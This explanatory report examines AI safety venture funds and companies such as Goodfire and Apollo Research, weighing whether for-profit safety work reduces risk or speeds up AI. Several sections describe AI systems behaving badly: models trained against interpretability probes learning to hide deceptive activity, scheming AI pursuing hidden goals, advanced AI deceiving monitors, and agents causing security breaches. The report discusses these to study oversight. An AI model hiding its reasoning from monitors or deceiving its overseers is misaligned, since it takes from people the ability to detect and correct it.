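In the interview, McCormick said that Halcyon had started 16 organisations and companies in two years and helped them raise about $250 million. A later profile on Founder Lodge gives more than 20 organisations and more than $300 million. These totals come only from Halcyon, and "helped" could mean anything from paying a founder's first salary to making an introduction. Most of the money came from other investors and donors, some of whom would have found these founders anyway.

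### Seldon Labs

Seldon Labs is an accelerator, which invests in a group of startups and trains their founders together for a few months. Kran previously founded Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and Metz worked in venture capital and private equity. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, they invest up to $500,000 per company. That is five times what Ralston offers.

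Seldon Labs disclosed a $53,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. The grant is smaller than Seldon's maximum investment, so nearly all the money for companies must come from other sources, such as Seldon's private investors.

Seldon's first group included Andon Labs, Lucid and Workshop Labs. Seldon says its companies together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The contracts show that frontier laboratories will pay for some outside safety products, although Seldon did not publish the size of the contracts.

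The second group finished in April 2026 with six teams. Seldon Lab advertised automated cyber defence for critical infrastructure, new methods for controlling AI systems, and monitoring techniques that outperform Anthropic's Opus model at 1% of the cost. If the monitoring claim is confirmed outside Seldon's own tests, it could be important, because companies are more likely to check everything an AI agent does when checking is cheap.

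Seldon is unusual in having answered a question about its counterfactual effect. When Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French AI safety centre, asked what difference the first programme had made, Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, which is under 6% of $10 million. He also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round and said the company had independently reported this. It is unclear how much the two claims overlap, but by Kran's account the companies might well have raised most of their money without the programme.

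Kran's other claims are harder to measure. He said Seldon had helped companies re-register as public benefit corporations and had blocked a "predatory investor" who he thought might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. Preventing that could be worth more than any investment, but the 40% is Kran's guess about something that never happened.

He conceded that Seldon had less direct effect on the companies' strategy, because the founders already had strong opinions. Seldon also lists drift away from safety-critical problems as one of its most likely ways to fail. If that happened, it says, its backers would still get several competent teams working on related tools, "but with lower impact density".

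### Mythos Ventures and Lionheart Ventures

Maini, a former DeepMind researcher, raised $14 million for Mythos's first fund from more than four dozen investors, according to Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023). The investors included Tallinn's firm Metaplanet.

Mythos Ventures looks for companies that more capable AI won't make obsolete, that offer very large improvements over existing businesses, and that benefit society. Reducing the risk of catastrophe is one way to satisfy the third test, but a company can also satisfy it by tackling some other social problem. Of the first three companies Maini named, none is an AI safety business:

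- Elicit makes an AI research assistant. It grew out of Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, and became a public benefit corporation.
- Monumental uses robots to carve stone for buildings.
- ValueBase estimates property values, partly to make it easier for governments to tax land.

Mythos later joined Goodfire's seed round, which brings its share of safety companies to one in four. Maini also promised to analyse AI risks before each investment and to encourage safety measures across the industry. These steps could make an ordinary AI company somewhat safer, at least while it is small.

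Lionheart, led by Langer, invests in mental health companies as well as AI. It also owns shares in Anthropic, which puts it partly in Tallinn's position. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, even 0.01% of Anthropic would be worth about $110 million, nearly eight times the size of Mythos's first fund. An early investor could therefore have made more from a tiny stake in one laboratory than a safety specialist is likely to make from dozens of small companies, which makes it harder to rely on profit to draw investors towards safety.

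### The same companies, several times over

The six portfolios overlap heavily. Juniper, Halcyon and Mythos all backed Goodfire, and the Safe AI Fund appears to have too. Juniper, Halcyon and the Safe AI Fund all backed the AI Underwriting Company. Lucid has links to the same three funds and to Seldon. Adding up the table would therefore count some companies three or four times, and several funds can claim to have helped the same successful company.

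The people overlap as well. Kran is also a partner at Juniper, Fitz advises Seldon, and Ralston was the main speaker at Seldon's second demo day. Delphi Ventures, whose co-founder interviewed McCormick, has invested in Mythos, and Maini introduced the two men. A promising founder can probably meet all these investors within a few weeks. But a founder whose idea they all dislike may have nowhere else to go, and people who know each other this well may share blind spots.

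Goodfire is the clearest financial success so far. It raised $150 million in a Series B that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Both figures are at least six times Walker's medians for Series B rounds. Goodfire's seed investors probably have a large gain on paper.

Juniper invested again in Goodfire's Series B, but B Capital led the round. Other investors included Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt. A fund that owned 1% of the company would have had to invest about $1.5 million to keep that share, more than half of what DNV gave Juniper's second fund.

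## Do safety companies reduce risk or speed up AI?

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether companies such as Goodfire and Apollo Research make it safer. Supporters say selling safety products is the fastest way to get them used. Sceptics reply that these products fix the faults that now make customers hesitate, and so help AI spread before anyone can control it.

### The case for selling safety

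Ralston compares AI with aviation. He says about five billion passengers a year board planes without hesitation because decades of careful work made flying one of the safest ways to travel. He expects AI to stall unless people come to trust it in the same way, and he doubts that philanthropy or regulation alone can produce enough safety work.

Companies have access to more money than nonprofits. Venture investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025, whereas Tallinn thinks the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety. A company can also offer shares to engineers who might otherwise join a frontier laboratory. If one investor loses interest, a company can look for another, but nonprofits have only a few large grant-makers to turn to.

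Customers also provide a test that grant-makers don't. A nonprofit can work on the wrong problem for years if its funders like the idea, but a company soon notices if nobody is buying. A company that monitors AI agents inside a bank's systems can also see how they fail in real use and stop a bad action before it takes effect. Cloudflare began by speeding up web pages and now makes security decisions that affect much of the internet. An AI safety company might gain a similar position, and governments could then require protections that are already on sale.

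*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a post from the consulting business AE, adds that a successful startup leaves behind an experienced team and people rich enough to fund the next one. The post thanks Lionheart head David Langer and Goodfire head Eric Ho for feedback, and both stand to gain if it persuades investors.

### The case against

Hospitals, banks and armies have a reason to keep people in charge as long as AI systems invent facts and ignore instructions. Sceptics fear that a company that fixes these faults will remove that reason and do nothing about rarer, more dangerous failures. A laboratory might also use a new safety technique to justify building more powerful models at the same level of risk.

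Some sceptics object to any AI startup, because each one attracts more investment to the field. Others worry about mission drift and usually cite Anthropic. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a founder whose organisation automates safety research describes the contradictory advice such founders get. One person tells them that evaluating models is "just doing the homework for the labs", and another says that testing models' safeguards isn't the core of the problem.

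One commenter there claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good. The commenter later limited this claim to general-purpose frontier laboratories, and said that narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up the most powerful AI probably do good. Many of the startups in the safety funds' portfolios fit that description, though Goodfire fits it less clearly.

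### Would someone else have paid?

Safety funds can take credit for a company only if it would otherwise have raised less money, or raised it later. That is very doubtful for Goodfire's larger rounds. Menlo Ventures led its $50 million Series A, and Lightspeed, Anthropic and B Capital took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. B Capital led the Series B in February 2026, and four existing investors besides Juniper put in more money, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026). Goodfire could therefore almost certainly have replaced Juniper with another investor.

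Investors also offered Apollo more than it wanted to take when it began accepting venture money in January 2026, according to Apollo Research (2026). The firm 50Y led the seed round, and Juniper and the Safe AI Fund were among the other investors.

If other investors would have provided the same money, the funds deserve little credit or blame for what these companies do. The choice of investor might still affect how a company behaves later.

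Supporters reply that companies can take a surprisingly long time to build useful products. Online payments existed in the 1990s, yet Stripe, which made them easy for programmers to add to a website, started only in 2010. A fund that gets a safety product built six months sooner has achieved something, even if another company would have built it eventually. This argument is most plausible for the earliest funding, such as Halcyon's career grants.

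Some of the money also turns existing nonprofit work into for-profit work and adds little new work. Luthien was a nonprofit until it joined the second group at Seldon, which accepts only for-profit companies. It had other reasons to convert, since grants came slowly and the US tax authorities had not yet ruled on its charitable status. But the team already existed, so Seldon at most sped up its work.

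Funds could largely settle the question by publishing what other offers each founder had at the time and tracking what happened to the founders they narrowly turned down. If most of those founders raised money elsewhere and built much the same thing, the funds' money made little difference.

### More safety or more AI?

Ralston's argument partly supports the sceptics. He says that investors in safety startups are "chasing returns", and that wider use of AI will follow as a side effect. For some buyers, wider use is the main attraction. An executive at DNV, which invested in Juniper's second fund, calls AI assurance "essential to unlocking AI's full potential". Apollo sells Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write software and enforces a company's rules on them. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, promises engineers "safer autonomy", meaning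 that customers can let the agents do more on their own.

Giving AI agents more work can cancel out the benefit of a safety product. Suppose a monitor halves the rate at which agents make serious mistakes. If the customer then gives them 50% more work, the total number of serious mistakes still falls by a quarter. If it gives them three times as much work, the total rises by half.

The comparison with aviation is too favorable to AI safety companies. Airlines couldn't hide their crashes, and the engineers who made crashes rarer reduced the danger that passengers feared. An AI safety product can make everyday errors rarer without reducing the chance of a catastrophe, and customers may then trust the system with more than they should.

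Supporters answer that faults never slowed laboratories much, because laboratories race for money and national advantage and would release their models with or without outside safety products. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 support this view. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire. OpenAI had evidently gone ahead without understanding its systems well enough, and looked for better tools afterwards. Faults might still slow customers, such as a cautious hospital, even if they hardly slow laboratories.

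A safety company could test whether its product reduces risk or speeds up AI by recording, before and after customers install it, how much work their agents do, how often a person checks that work, and how many serious failures occur.

### Goodfire and training on interpretability

Goodfire sells a platform that uses interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, to debug, reshape and monitor models and to extract scientific knowledge from them. It names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model made by another company, Prima Mente. That work has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't obviously speed up the race between AI laboratories either.

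The dispute is about using interpretability to train models. Researchers can build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is making something up. They can use the probe to inspect a finished model, or use it during training to reward the model when the probe detects no problem. Critics fear that using the probe in training makes it useless for inspection, because the model may learn to hide the activity that the probe detects while behaving just as badly. Researchers would then lose one of the few ways to catch a model that deceives them.

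*Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI safety researchers' name for training a model against the tools meant to monitor it. A commenter on the post concedes that Goodfire seems to be doing something structurally different, but leaves open whether the difference matters.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, agrees that simple versions fail. The company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes two ways to avoid the problem. In the first, the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't alter, so the model gains nothing by rearranging its internal activity. Goodfire halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements) with this method. McGrath reports that it kept working over billions of tokens (fragments of text), and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

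The second method is more ambitious. Each piece of training text teaches a model several things. A text that solves maths problems in pirate slang, for example, teaches both maths and pirate slang. Goodfire uses interpretability to split the change that a text makes to the model into labelled parts, so that an engineer can keep the maths and discard the slang. Simply deleting the slang part doesn't work, because the model still learns it in another way. McGrath says that other algorithms do work, though so far mostly on fairly simple behaviours.

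He suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, to keep an independent check. He admits that such solutions are still hypothetical, and that the tools may share assumptions. If they do, a model that has learned to fool one might fool the others.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, written by a researcher who has worked on such methods, defends studying them. The post argues that nobody yet knows how easily probes break, and that interpretability has not yet proved reliable enough to serve as a final test of a model's honesty. The researcher is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, because they put constant pressure on the model to become unreadable.

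Several critics who replied were less worried about the research than about Goodfire selling it. They expect laboratories to use any technique that seems to work unless someone has already proved it harmful. One could not see how Goodfire would make the more than $1.2 billion in future profits that investors expected unless it helped train frontier models. The post's author was also somewhat confused about this, but thought that scientific discoveries might be lucrative, or that investors were speculating on a fashionable field. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which makes the critic's guess more plausible. But OpenAI was trying to explain security breaches at the time, a use most critics would welcome.

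Goodfire's methods could also make AI more capable. McGrath expects them to help models learn more from each example and get more out of the same computing power. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models openly, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. The same tool made the model safer and meant its developers didn't have to give up those improvements. McGrath says Goodfire isn't trying to build self-improving superintelligence, but he can't promise that none of its customers are.

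Researchers could partly test the worry about hidden deception by training two models to deceive, then correcting one with Goodfire's methods and the other with ordinary training. A separate team with different tools would then look for any remaining deception.

### How little the world spends on safety

Supporters often argue that safety companies are too small to speed up AI much. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* says that any advances they make by accident would be negligible compared with everyone else's. It also cites AE's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. These researchers know the field, but they were judging whether work like their own should go ahead.

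Estimates of the imbalance between safety and capabilities funding vary a lot. Supporters of for-profit safety work cite a ratio of roughly 1 to 250, usually without explaining what either side includes. When Hsu suggested 1 to 1,000, Tallinn replied that the ratio was probably even more extreme. His $1 trillion figure covers AI infrastructure and energy as well as training, while his safety figure is for research.

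Both estimates could be right if they count capabilities spending differently. If the world spends $1 billion on safety, a ratio of 1 to 250 implies $250 billion on capabilities, which might be reasonable for a count that leaves out many of the data centres. If the first estimate also used Tallinn's $1 trillion for capabilities, it would imply $4 billion for safety, at least four times what he thinks is being spent.

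Tallinn admits that the answer depends on what counts as safety. Juniper's forecast, which defines it very broadly, implies sales of about $14.5 billion in 2026, about one-seventieth of Tallinn's $1 trillion figure.

Whichever figure is right, the low ratio of safety spending to AI spending is a good reason to want more safety work, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of speeding up AI, because very large companies can use what a small one invents. If a tenth of Tallinn's $1 trillion is spent on training, a method that made training 1% more efficient would save $1 billion, as much as he estimates the whole world spends on safety. The small size of safety spending is therefore a good reason not to worry that a company insuring AI agents will speed up AI, but a poor one if the company improves how laboratories train models.

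### Will anyone pay to prevent a catastrophe?

Companies buy protection against losses they would bear themselves. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so a company that paid to prevent one would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit. Ralston accepts that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers. The founder in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* found it hard to think of large markets for important safety work outside cybersecurity and model evaluations.

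Apollo is a useful test because it began as a nonprofit project to study extreme risks, especially scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. According to the Foresight Institute, Apollo's evaluations appear in the published safety reports for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo said in January 2026 that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale, so it became a public benefit corporation.

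This is evidence that some customers will pay to investigate a grave risk. But those customers are a few laboratories that can choose how much testing to buy. To reach a larger market, Apollo sells Watcher to security and engineering managers, whose immediate worry is what their coding agents are doing today. Apollo says it concentrates on problems whose solutions should carry over to much more powerful systems. If they do, ordinary customers will be paying for research on future dangers whether or not they believe in them. The solutions could fail to carry over if advanced AI learns to deceive monitors that work well on today's agents.

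Apollo has eager customers but still expects donations to support its governance work and some of its research. Its accounts would be the best evidence of whether its business model works. The model works if sales come to pay for research on scheming that no customer ordered, but if that research shrinks whenever donations do, Ralston's concession applies even to one of the strongest companies in his portfolio.

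### Can investors or legal rules prevent drift?

Apollo has taken more precautions than most startups. One of its three board seats is a "mission seat" for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. If the board grows to six, a second seat will become a mission seat. Either way, mission directors hold a third of the votes, so the other directors can presumably outvote them if they agree. Apollo also bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside firm it hired, so the charity's assets did not simply pass to investors.

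Weiss (2026), a law article on companies designed to restrain profit-seeking, finds that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around, especially when shareholders have strategic reasons to invest or can benefit indirectly. For example, a cap would do little to restrain an AI lab that bought shares in a safety company to get its technology. A commenter in the startup discussion pointed out that caps can also encourage risk. If investors can receive at most 100 times their money and another party gets the rest, that party wants the company to aim for returns far above 100 times.

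Public benefit status is in some ways weaker than a cap, since directors decide how much weight to give the mission. Investors who care about safety may help for a while, but Apollo's investors range from Juniper to the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, and later funding rounds will bring in others.

Supporters reasonably argue that nonprofits drift too, towards whatever grant-makers and academic conferences reward. They add that a company should change course if its original plan was bad. This makes drift harder to measure, because a company can describe almost any move towards paying customers as learning from the market.

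Apollo's record as a company is short and mixed. In January it described its mission as reducing extreme risks from frontier AI. Its website later described the mission as "safe and secure AI development and deployment", which would suit almost any security company, although Apollo Research still listed a science of scheming first among its activities. In September, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the same access as a laboratory's employees, because tests on a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Laboratories may not welcome this argument from a supplier, but such access would also bring Apollo more work.

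On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Apollo and Goodfire among its first four embedded assessors, outside organisations that examine its models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods. Goodfire will put those rules to the test, because Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, owns part of it and OpenAI has explored buying it. A sale at $5 billion would value Goodfire at four times its February valuation and bring its tools inside a frontier laboratory. It would also end Goodfire's independence from one of the companies it is supposed to assess.
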